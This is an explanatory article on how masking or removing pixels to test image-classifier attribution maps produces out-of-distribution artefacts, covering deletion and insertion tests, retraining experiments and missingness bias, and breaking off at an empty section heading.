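# Out-of-distribution artefacts when image pixels are masked or removed

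## How pixels are removed to test what a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program that predicts what a picture shows. People who build or audit classifiers often want to know which part of the picture led to the prediction. One common way to find out is to remove some pixels, run the classifier again and see how its confidence changes. If its confidence in "dog" drops sharply when the dog's face is removed, the face presumably contributed to the prediction.

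But a photograph with a hole in it is also unusual, and classifiers can behave erratically on unusual photographs. Part of the collapse may therefore be an artefact of how the researcher removed the pixels, rather than an effect of losing the face. This problem is awkward because researchers use pixel removal both to produce explanations of what a classifier does and to grade those explanations.

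### What a classifier puts out

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using numbers learned from labelled examples. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied an early one in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Its input was an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Its output covered 1,000 classes, and it was trained on 1.3 million photographs.

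The last layer of such a network produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

Confidence, in most of this literature, means the probability of one chosen class, usually the one the classifier ranked first on the intact image.

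Removing pixels can lower a class's probability without changing that class's logit. Suppose there are only three classes, with logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for ball, so the probability of dog is about 0.87. If covering part of the picture raises the cat logit to 5 and leaves the other two alone, the probability of dog drops to about 0.50. For this reason, *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) measures logits when it removes pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, instead recommend measuring the probability or the accuracy (the share of images that the classifier labels correctly). Their reason is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can rise or fall without any change in what the classifier predicts. Both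 points are sound, and anyone comparing two removal experiments has to check which quantity each of them recorded.

### Attribution maps and the missing answer key

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. Researchers usually display it as a heat map laid over the photograph. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) uses "attribution map" only for maps that can also mark evidence against a class with negative scores, and calls a map without negative scores a saliency map.

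There are dozens of ways to compute an attribution map, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So it would be good to know which map is right.

Checking whether a saliency map highlights the area inside a person's outline of an object tests whether the map matches the person's view of what matters, which may differ from what the classifier uses. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. A classifier may have learned to recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, and a map that correctly highlighted the road would score worse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every X-ray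 with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier learns to detect the cross, so a correct map highlights it, and a doctor looking at the map wrongly concludes that the map is faulty. Empty space can also be evidence. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out that the missing stroke on the left is part of what identifies a handwritten 3.

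*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the world (the tumour) and the features that influence this particular model (the cross). An attribution map should be judged against the second. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, nobody knows those features in advance, which is why the map is needed.

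Researchers can partly avoid this problem by building artificial images in which they know which pixels identify the class. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same pool, so the background could not reveal the class. Networks trained on these images reached about 99% accuracy, so it is reasonable to assume that they relied on the shapes. We can learn something about the methods from such images, but not which pixels a classifier uses in a photograph of a dog, so for photographs researchers resort to removing pixels.

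### Removal as a way of producing explanations

The idea is subtraction. Take an image x, take away a region S, and call the difference in output the importance of S:

importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

where f is the confidence (or the logit, for those who prefer it). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that rest on this principle. According to their analysis the methods differ in just three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to watch, and how to boil many removals down to one score per feature.

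The simplest method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Low values on a map of these probabilities show where the classifier is sensitive. One of their test pictures shows a Pomeranian and a ball. The network's top answer was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. In a picture of a car with writing on its side, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

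Occlusion is easy to carry out but rather slow. When Petsiuk and colleagues used it for comparison, they moved a 64-pixel-wide square 8 pixels at a time, which takes 441 runs of the network for a 224 by 224 pixel image, one for each position. Occlusion also tests only one place at a time. If a picture contains two dogs, hiding either one may change the output very little, and the map will then show both as unimportant.

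LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes many regions at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method roughly as follows. An algorithm first divides the image into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour. LIME then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of super-pixels turned grey, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of the class in question. Finally, it fits a linear model to these probabilities. The model is a weighted sum of on/off variables, one for each super-pixel, which are on where the patch is kept and off where it is grey. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, with a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.

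The fitted weights are the explanation. A weight of 0.4 on the patch over the dog's face would mean that, in the linear model, showing the face adds 0.4 to the probability of dog. LIME limits how many super-pixels can have nonzero weights to keep the explanation readable.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports the default settings as 50 super-pixels and 1,000 random pictures. Each super-pixel can be kept or removed, which allows about a million billion combinations, so the sample covers only a tiny fraction of them. Many of the sampled pictures are also more than half grey. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. A weighted sum poorly describes a classifier that is strongly non-linear even near the original image, and some behaviour does not depend on any particular region. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned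 pictures "retro", no set of super-pixels will explain that.

### Removal as a way of grading explanations

Samek and colleagues used the same operation to test the maps themselves. If a map ranks the regions of an image correctly, removing the top-ranked regions should quickly degrade the prediction. In their version of this deletion test, they replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues published a version three years later that sets a batch of pixels to zero at each step and records the probability, until no pixels remain.

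Pixels can be removed in two orders, most relevant first or least relevant first. If the map is good, removing the highest-scored pixels first should make the classifier's confidence fall steeply, while starting with the lowest-scored pixels should leave it high for a long time. Researchers usually summarise either curve by the area under it, with the fraction of pixels removed, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis.

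In an invented example, a classifier assigns a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog, and a tester removes a fifth of the pixels at a time.

| Pixels removed | Most relevant first | Random order | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
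| Area under the curve | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The area under each curve is the sum of the strips beneath the straight lines joining its points. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, the first strip has a width of 0.2 and an average height of 0.70, so it contributes 0.14, and the five strips together come to about 0.27. All three curves start and end at the same values because the order of removal does not affect the intact image or the fully blank one. An area of 0.27 means little by itself, so the random column provides a comparison. *EvalAttAI* (2023) states the usual criterion, which is that a map does well if its curve falls clearly faster than it does under random removal.

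The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting with all pixels removed and restoring them in the map's order, highest-scoring first. Here, a good map makes the class probability rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred copy of the photograph because a classifier can mistake sharp fragments on a plain background for whole objects. They note, for example, that it may classify an oval fragment as a balloon.

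RISE averages thousands of random masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier confident. The 2018 paper that introduced RISE compared it with LIME and the sliding square on ResNet-50, a convolutional network widely used at the time. The deletion areas were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for the sliding square, where lower is better. These gaps are small, and rankings of methods have often depended on gaps of about this size.

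More recently, Domeniconi and colleagues tested scores of this kind with deliberately worthless maps, using 1,000 photographs and four networks. One map, which had the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, did about as well as real attribution maps on Average Drop, a popular score that multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence remains. Multiplying by 0.5 only dims the picture. A score that averaged the gap between the curves for the two removal orders, at 20, 40, 60 and 80% removed, correctly rated the worthless maps lower. In the invented example, that average gap is 0.46. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists other choices that can affect a result: the size of the regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the probability of the predicted class or of the true one.

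### Why a pixel cannot simply be absent

Covert and colleagues point out that most models need all their features to make a prediction, so removing a feature, such as a pixel, takes more than withholding it.

Zeiler and Fergus used a convolutional network, which needs a value at every pixel. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, across the whole grid and multiplies each filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath. Even a zero stands for a colour in their network, the average at that position, because they subtracted the average training image from every input. Removing pixels from a convolutional network's input therefore means replacing them with something else, and the experimenter has to choose what, such as grey, noise, a blur or generated scenery.

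A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a set, with each patch tagged with its position. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) describes the standard form. Because the patches are separate inputs, researchers can leave some out without putting anything in their place.

With a convolutional network, though, the tester has to use images that are part photograph and part filler. A classifier's training distribution is the population of images from which its training examples came, and an image unlike that population is out-of-distribution. Training adjusts the network to classify images from this distribution correctly, but does not constrain its answers on other images. The network still gives an answer for those images, because softmax returns probabilities that add up to 1 whether the input is a photograph, a half-grey photograph or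 a plain grey rectangle.

Each step of a deletion test moves the image further out of distribution. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) masks at most 15% of the pixels for this reason, but most of a full deletion curve lies beyond that point. In the table above, randomly removing 40% of the pixels reduced the confidence from 0.90 to 0.45. Some of those pixels showed the dog, and the curve alone doesn't separate the effect of losing them from the effect of the filler.

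## Lost information and distribution shift as rival causes of a confidence drop

The argument against taking a deletion curve at face value has four premises:

1. Training does not constrain a classifier's answers on out-of-distribution images.
2. Replacing pixels with filler produces such images.
3. The classifier's confidence in them can fall even if the replaced pixels did not matter.
4. A deletion test records only the total fall.

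The size of the confidence drop therefore does not measure how much the removed pixels mattered. How serious this problem is in practice has to be tested, since one grey pixel hardly makes a photograph unusual. Deletion tests may still rank attribution maps correctly, because the filler can distort the ranking only if it lowers confidence more for some maps' masks than for others.

### Splitting the drop in two

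Let x be the intact image, x′ the image after removal and f the classifier's confidence in the chosen class. The drop then has two parts:

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − g] + [g − f(x′)]

Here g is the confidence of an ideal reader, an imaginary classifier that knows which pixels are missing and draws the right conclusion from the others. The difference f(x) − g is the information lost, and g − f(x′) is the artefact. Suppose a classifier gives an intact photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog, so f(x) = 0.90, and a tester greys out the dog's face. An ideal reader would still put the probability at 0.70 based on the legs and tail, so g = 0.70, but the classifier's confidence f(x′) falls to 0.40. Then 0.20 of the drop is lost information and 0.30 is artefact. An artefact can also be negative, for instance if grey filler resembles elephant hide and raises the classifier's confidence in "elephant"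 above g.

A tester can observe f(x) and f(x′) but not g. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, split the fall in accuracy into the same two parts and point out that an experiment measures only their sum. Researchers have proposed several definitions of g, some of which need a second model to fill the masked region with plausible content.

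An invented example shows how the artefact can reverse a ranking. For each of two maps of a dog picture, a tester removes the tenth of the pixels that the map ranks highest. Map A marks a solid patch over the dog's face. Map B marks isolated pixels across the picture, mostly in the background. The control removes randomly chosen pixels.

| | Map A | Map B | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the intact image, f(x) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
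| Confidence of an ideal reader, g | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Confidence after removal, f(x′) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Lost information | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Artefact | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total drop | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The deletion test ranks map B first and map A last, behind random pixels, although the pixels under map A held four times as much of the evidence as those under map B. The random-pixel control shows that map B is hardly better than chance. But it underrates map A, because removing a solid patch disturbs the classifier much less than removing scattered pixels.

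### Removing 90% of the pixels at random

The best-known evidence that the artefact can be large comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labelled 76.68% of intact test images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour of the data set reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

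Hooker and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on images with the same kind of damage, and these averaged 63.53% accuracy over five runs. The surviving tenth of the pixels therefore still held substantial information about the class, though that result alone might suggest it held almost none. If the new networks' accuracy is used in place of g, lost information would account for about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and artefact would account for the other 63.

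Counting the pixels makes it less surprising that so much survives. A tenth of a 224 by 224 image is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71 by 71 thumbnail, and random removal leaves them spread over the whole picture. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to be alike, which Hooker and colleagues suggest is one reason for the redundancy.

The 63-point gap is still only an approximate measure of the artefact, because the retrained network may rely on different cues from the original. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that retraining lets a classifier use cues it had previously ignored. For example, the original ResNet-50 might have recognised a dog's breed by the texture of its fur, which scattered removal destroys, and the retrained one by outline and coarse colour. The original network would then have lost the evidence it relied on, and some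 of its failure would have occurred with any filler.

The size of the artefact depends on what we expect of the ideal reader. If g is the best answer that any classifier could extract from the remaining pixels, the retrained accuracy is a lower bound, since a better network might extract more, and the artefact is at least 63 points of accuracy. If g may draw only on the kinds of evidence that the original network used, the retrained accuracy could be much too high, and the artefact correspondingly smaller. The experiment gives no way to choose between these definitions. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) objects that all such tests use either images or a model that differ from those in actual use. Under either definition, though, the drop to 0.5% is poor evidence that the class information has gone.

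### Sixteen features, four of them informative

Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial example in which they knew the informative features. Each data point x has 16 features, and its label y depends on a hidden number z:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

Only the first four of the 16 entries in the list a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z. The number η is noise that all 16 features share, in proportions set by the list d, and ε is a smaller noise term. The random quantities all come from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

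Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in three orders: the true order of importance, a random order and the true order reversed. In the reversed order, the first 12 features removed contain no information about z. Accuracy still fell quickly when the model was not refitted, but when they refitted it after each removal, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones began to be removed. They concluded that testing without retraining had wrongly made the worst possible ranking look good.

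That conclusion holds for the data but is doubtful for the fitted model. Consider just two features, with the coefficients set to 1 and a separate small noise term for each:

x₁ = z/10 + η + ε₁/10 (informative)

x₂ = η + ε₂/10 (uninformative)

In x₁ the shared noise is ten times as large as the trace of z. A model that uses x₁ alone therefore gets the sign of z right only about 53% of the time. But subtracting x₂ cancels η:

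x₁ − x₂ = (z + ε₁ − ε₂)/10

The sign of this difference matches that of z about 70% of the time. A least-squares fit finds nearly this solution, giving x₂ a weight almost equal and opposite to that of x₁. Replacing x₂ with its average, zero, brings back the shared noise and lowers accuracy to about 53%. So the model used x₂, even though x₂ by itself contains no information about the label.

The full example works the same way. With separate noise in each feature, the weight on an uninformative feature j is proportional to −dⱼ(a·d)/(|d|² + 1/100), where a·d is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and d, and |d|² is the sum of the squares of the entries of d. This weight is zero only by coincidence. After the 12 uninformative features are removed, a refitted model can cancel η by combining the four informative features, because each mixes z and η in a different proportion.

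The features a model uses can differ from those that are informative in the data, as with the tumour and the cross in the X-rays. The refitted model shows that the data contain enough information without the 12 features, but the drop without refitting shows that the original model depended on them. An ideal reader of the remaining features would do nearly as well as before, so under the split above, almost the whole drop is artefact. Yet a map that gave those 12 features a score of zero would misdescribe the original model. A photograph classifier could similarly depend on a patch of white wall, using it to correct for the colour of the light on a bird.

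Refitting also has a limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Attribution maps produce masks of very different shapes. Some methods score each pixel from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as that pixel's value changes. Their highest scores tend to fall on isolated pixels. Grad-CAM instead computes a coarse map in one of the network's last layers and enlarges it to the size of the image, so its highest scores form solid blobs.

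Removing isolated pixels creates many more unnatural edges than removing a solid block. If 9,000 pixels, or 18%, are removed from a 224 by 224 image as one central square, there are about 380 places where a filler pixel touches an original one, compared with about 29,000 if the pixels are removed at random. A filter 7 pixels square, like those in the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, would cover only original pixels at nearly four out of five positions in the image with the square removed, but at only about one in 16,000 with random removal.

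In 2019, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* reported that, for several attribution methods, replacing the top-scored pixels with black changed the output of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, about as much as replacing random pixels did. The paper attributed this to the many separate edges that random removal creates, and proposed removing the least relevant pixels first. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the replacement pixels still create edges.

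Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found a stronger version of the same effect. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, random masks lowered both accuracy and the class score faster than Grad-CAM masks. The gap was largest at the start and shrank as they removed more pixels. Of the six attribution methods they tested, the three that did best all marked isolated pixels, while the other three marked adjoining ones. They saw this pattern whether they filled the removed pixels with zeros or random noise.

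To examine the two causes together, Wang and Wang took the N pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest, with N between 15,000 and 30,000, and removed a random subset of them. The removed pixels were therefore ones that Grad-CAM rated as important, but they were often isolated from one another. These mixed masks lowered performance faster than either Grad-CAM masks or entirely random ones. The difference between mixed and Grad-CAM masks was largest with about half of the N pixels removed, which is also the proportion that creates the most edges when pixels are removed at random within a region.

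This fits the isolation account well, but some of the advantage may come from lost information. Random removal thins out the texture of a whole region, whereas a compact mask of the same size leaves part of the region untouched. Wang and Wang acknowledge that they could not change how isolated the pixels were without also changing the area the mask covered.

The same ambiguity appears in *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves and tests two maps, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, on 200 images. Both maps did worse than random removal, with areas under the deletion curve of 0.356 and 0.340 against 0.225 (lower is better). The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease extend across it, so a compact deletion leaves plenty of evidence behind. This is plausible, but the same network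 kept over 90% accuracy under all but the most severe blur, while strong pixel noise reduced it to 20%. A network so sensitive to fine-grained noise may also react badly to the scattered filler that random removal introduces, and the deletion test cannot separate this reaction from the effect of losing diseased tissue.

One response is to improve the control. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), on software that flags unusual events in video, compares its deletions with an equal number of random deletions. This control may be enough for that method, which regenerates the input instead of leaving filler in it. When filler is left in the input, the control should match the pattern of the deletions as well as their number.

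Brocki and Chung constructed such a control by borrowing masks from other images and shifting them by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. A borrowed mask has the texture of a real one but lies in the wrong place. It should therefore remove about the same amount of relevant information whether the tester starts with its highest or its lowest scores, and any difference between the two results should come from the artefact. From this they derived an upper bound:

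artefact in F ≤ U + (Fₛ − Uₛ)

F is the accuracy lost when the most relevant pixels are masked first, measured as the area above the accuracy curve up to a chosen fraction of pixels. U is the same measure when the least relevant pixels are masked first, and Fₛ and Uₛ are the values of F and U for borrowed masks. Using ResNet-50 and a blurred filler, Brocki and Chung found that with the fraction set at 20%, the bound was small enough to rank four gradient-based methods, all of which did better than random.

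The bound assumes that removing pixels never improves the prediction by removing misleading evidence. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) gives some reason to doubt this. When the pixels with the most negative scores were removed first in its experiments, logits initially rose in networks whose training included perturbed images, as expected when counter-evidence is removed, but fell immediately in networks without this training. If removing counter-evidence also raises accuracy, the gain can offset part of the artefact in U, and the bound will be too low.

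### How the problem grows with the fraction removed

The retrained networks of Hooker and colleagues give an idea of how slowly class information disappears when pixels are removed at random. They used ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). The table gives the test accuracy of networks trained and tested on images with the stated fraction of pixels missing.

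| Pixels removed at random | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| 10% | 72.65% | 80.66% | 60.11% |
| 30% | 71.02% | 78.30% | 55.65% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 75.80% | 51.10% |
| 70% | 67.06% | 72.98% | 46.45% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |

The bird photographs lose the most accuracy, perhaps because species often differ in small markings. Even there, a network with retraining keeps more than half of its original accuracy when 90% of the pixels are removed. A network without retraining loses far more, so most of the later part of its curve reflects something other than a lack of class information in the image. Brocki and Chung found that this makes methods hard to compare, because blurring 40% of the pixels had already removed most of the accuracy for every method except random ranking.

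Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured the drift at each step as the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and that of the nearest training image. For ResNet-50, averaged over 11 kinds of filler, most of the area under the deletion curve came from early steps, when the images were still mostly in-distribution. In the insertion test, which starts from an image made entirely of filler, 80% of the area came from out-of-distribution steps. Picard and colleagues infer that deletion could be the more reliable test, provided the filler removes information precisely.

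This is only partly reassuring. Although images become stranger as the test proceeds, the ranking can be most distorted early on, before every mask has ruined the prediction. The area under a deletion curve comes mainly from steps at which confidence is still high, so if an artefact makes confidence collapse early, the later steps add almost nothing. An image that has drifted only slightly by the distance measure can also cause a large change in output. Wang and Wang's result is consistent with this, since random masks had their greatest advantage over Grad-CAM at the beginning of the test.

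Removing a large share of an image's pixels remains common. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes up to 90% of the pixels in 128 steps, least relevant first, and replaces them with the average colour. This order keeps the supposed evidence in place for longest, but 90% of the pixels in the final images are still filler.

### Deleting less than 1% of the pixels

The simplest remedy is to remove only a few pixels. Ying, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Excitations*, removed less than 1% on the grounds that larger deletions take the image too far from the original. They expected this to avoid the problem with sharp edges as well.

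In an ordinary photograph, 1% is about 500 pixels out of 50,000, and because of redundancy they are unlikely to hold much of the evidence. Hooker and colleagues removed ten times as many, and their retrained networks still reached at least 69% accuracy on ImageNet, whichever of their maps they used to choose the pixels. Yet when Ying and colleagues tested VGG-16 on ImageNet with the best-scoring map for that network, the average probability drop was 0.06 after they removed 0.1% of the pixels and 0.54 after they removed 1%. A drop as large as 0.54 is hard to attribute mainly to missing information. More likely, the map identified pixels to which the network is unusually sensitive. Adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to mislead a classifier, exploit the same kind of sensitivity.

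The rankings also call for caution. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, did best in nearly all of these small deletions. It did extremely badly when Ying and colleagues instead removed up to 10% of the pixels, starting with the least relevant. Its success at 1% may owe much to edges, since it is also one of the three methods that Wang and Wang singled out for marking isolated pixels, although a map could in principle order its top pixels well and its bottom pixels badly.

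A strict limit therefore reduces both parts of the drop, and with redundant images it may reduce the lost information more than the artefact. The limit makes better sense where the evidence occupies a tiny area. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) studies very large images, including scans of whole tissue slides, where the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01% of the picture. Evenly spaced steps could remove all of it at once, so the deletion test starts with small steps and uses larger ones later. On the slides, it removes between 0.1% and 10% of the tissue patches. The paper also reports whether each map locates the evidence, because deletion may still take the image out of distribution.

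Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, train the network on images with one patch missing, then delete one patch at a time and check whether higher-scoring patches cause larger drops in output when removed. Deleting a patch creates far fewer edges than deleting the same number of scattered pixels, and the network has been trained on images of this kind. Like occlusion, though, the test removes only one region at a time, so redundant evidence can still look unimportant.

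## What classifiers predict when patches are missing

An accuracy figure, like the 0.5% that ResNet-50 scored with 90% of the pixels replaced, doesn't show which wrong labels the classifier chose. Suppose a tester hides part of each of 100 dog photographs and a classifier gets 20 of them wrong. Its accuracy is 80% whatever those 20 labels are. If they are a mixture of "wolf", "fox" and "cat", the classifier probably has too little evidence. If all 20 are "crossword puzzle", something about the masked images is pushing it towards that class.

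The repeated "crossword puzzle" predictions would be a case of missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use this term for the systematic distortion that appears when missing input is replaced with a stand-in, such as black pixels. The term is narrower than "artefact", which also covers errors scattered over hundreds of classes. A classifier with a strong missingness bias tends to give the same few answers for very different pictures when they are masked in similar ways.

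### Crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons

Jain and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square, and blacked out increasing numbers of them. They ran ResNet-50 on 10,000 test photographs. On intact photographs, its predictions were spread fairly evenly over the 1,000 classes. With half of the patches removed at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph dotted with black squares somewhat resembles.

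In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A vision transformer of similar size, with the same patches left out of its input, labelled it "flatworm" or "sea slug".

Random removal also hides parts of the flatworm, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, removing the most salient patches first and then the least salient first, as ranked by a saliency map for a standard ResNet-50. The network's predictions changed rapidly even when the least salient patches went first. These patches tend to lie in the background, so Jain and colleagues concluded that the filler was a more likely cause than the loss of what the patches showed. But they describe saliency as only a rough guide to relevance, and a network may use background that its saliency map ranks low.

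The content of the new predictions is better evidence. Jain and colleagues compared each changed prediction with the original using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. Two breeds of dog are close together in it, while a dog and a crossword puzzle are far apart. With a quarter of the image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. Missing information is unlikely to explain this, because the networks that Hooker and colleagues retrained still labelled 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly with 30% of the pixels gone. However, scattered pixels hide less than whole patches do.

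Filling the missing patches with the data set's average colour instead of black, or with a random colour for each image or each pixel, also caused the drift. It appeared in ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks as well. Patches 56 pixels wide caused less drift than small ones.

Jain and colleagues also tried a task closer to a real audit. They trained networks to list all the objects in a photograph, then blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs, except where they overlapped the box around another object. The list of other objects should stay much the same, but it changed more for ResNet-50 than for the transformer with the patches left out. Some of that change may be legitimate, since a person in tennis clothes is evidence for a racket. The two networks could also differ in how much they rely on such context.

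Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a stranger result with ResNet-50 and black filler. They removed either square patches or super-pixels computed with two standard algorithms, SLIC and Quickshift. The table shows accuracy averaged over the whole run, from no segments removed to all of them.

| Shape of the segments | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
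|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 squares | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| SLIC super-pixels | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.657 |
| Quickshift super-pixels | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.767 |

With square patches, removing random parts of the image did more damage than removing the most important parts first. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that salient patches are usually next to each other, so blacking them out makes one large blot, while blacking out random patches makes a maze. Wang and Wang saw the same effect with isolated pixels, but here the classifier's wrong predictions help to identify the cause. With super-pixels, removing the most important parts first did more damage, as expected. This may be partly because Balasubramanian and Feizi scored each super-pixel by adding up the saliency of its pixels, so large super-pixels tend to be removed first and the image empties faster.

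These results are from 2022 and depend on how the network was trained. Jain and colleagues varied their training photographs only by random cropping and mirroring. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 whose training included grey patches lost far less accuracy when they removed patches. Later work, such as the brain scan example below, shows that newer architectures still have the problem.

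### Measuring the skew

To put a number on the drift, a tester can run a classifier on a set of images twice, intact and masked, and compare how often each class comes up. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, do this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

skew = sum over all classes k of pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

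Here pₖ is the share of masked images that the classifier assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share of intact images it assigns to that class. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. It is zero if masking doesn't change how often the classifier predicts each class.

Suppose there are two classes, and a classifier assigns half of the intact images to each. After masking, it assigns 90% to the first class and 10% to the second:

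0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The skew is about 0.37 nats. If every masked image went to the first class, it would be ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum when intact images are split equally between two classes. The order of the two distributions matters, because swapping the masked and intact shares would give 0.51. The measure is infinite if any masked image receives a class that no intact image received, so testing with many classes requires a large set of images.

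Jain and colleagues, like Balasubramanian and Feizi, reported the entropy of the predicted classes instead, which is minus the sum of pₖ × ln pₖ. If the intact predictions are evenly spread across classes, subtracting this entropy from the logarithm of the number of classes gives the skew, so the two measures carry the same information. The entropy is 6.9 when predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes and 0 when they all fall in one class. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's runs with black squares, it averaged 2.6 when they removed patches at random and 4.6 when they removed the most salient patches first.

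Both measures depend only on totals, so they can miss changes in individual predictions. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 50 scans with a tumour and 50 without. If masking then swapped every label, all 100 would be wrong, but the classifier would still assign 50 scans to each class and the skew would be zero. The skew would also stay at zero if the confidence in every label fell from 0.99 to 0.51, because the measure counts only the top class. The share of images that keep their original label, which Jain and colleagues also recorded, would reveal the swap but not the fall in confidence.

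A skew above zero is not always an artefact either. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and a tester blacks out the whole image. An ideal reader, a hypothetical classifier that draws the right conclusion from whatever remains, could use only the 60% base rate. Its best guess would always be "healthy", so the skew would be ln(1 / 0.6), or 0.51 nats, without any distortion.

Averaging the probabilities instead of counting the labels would avoid this false alarm. The ideal reader would give each blank scan a 0.60 probability of being healthy, which matches the true share. The average also matches for partly masked scans, as long as the mask doesn't depend on the image. Losing evidence raises the probability for some scans and lowers it for others, but these changes cancel out over the whole set. So if the average probability of "healthy" drifts far from the true share, lost information can't be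 the reason.

### A visible tumour labelled "healthy"

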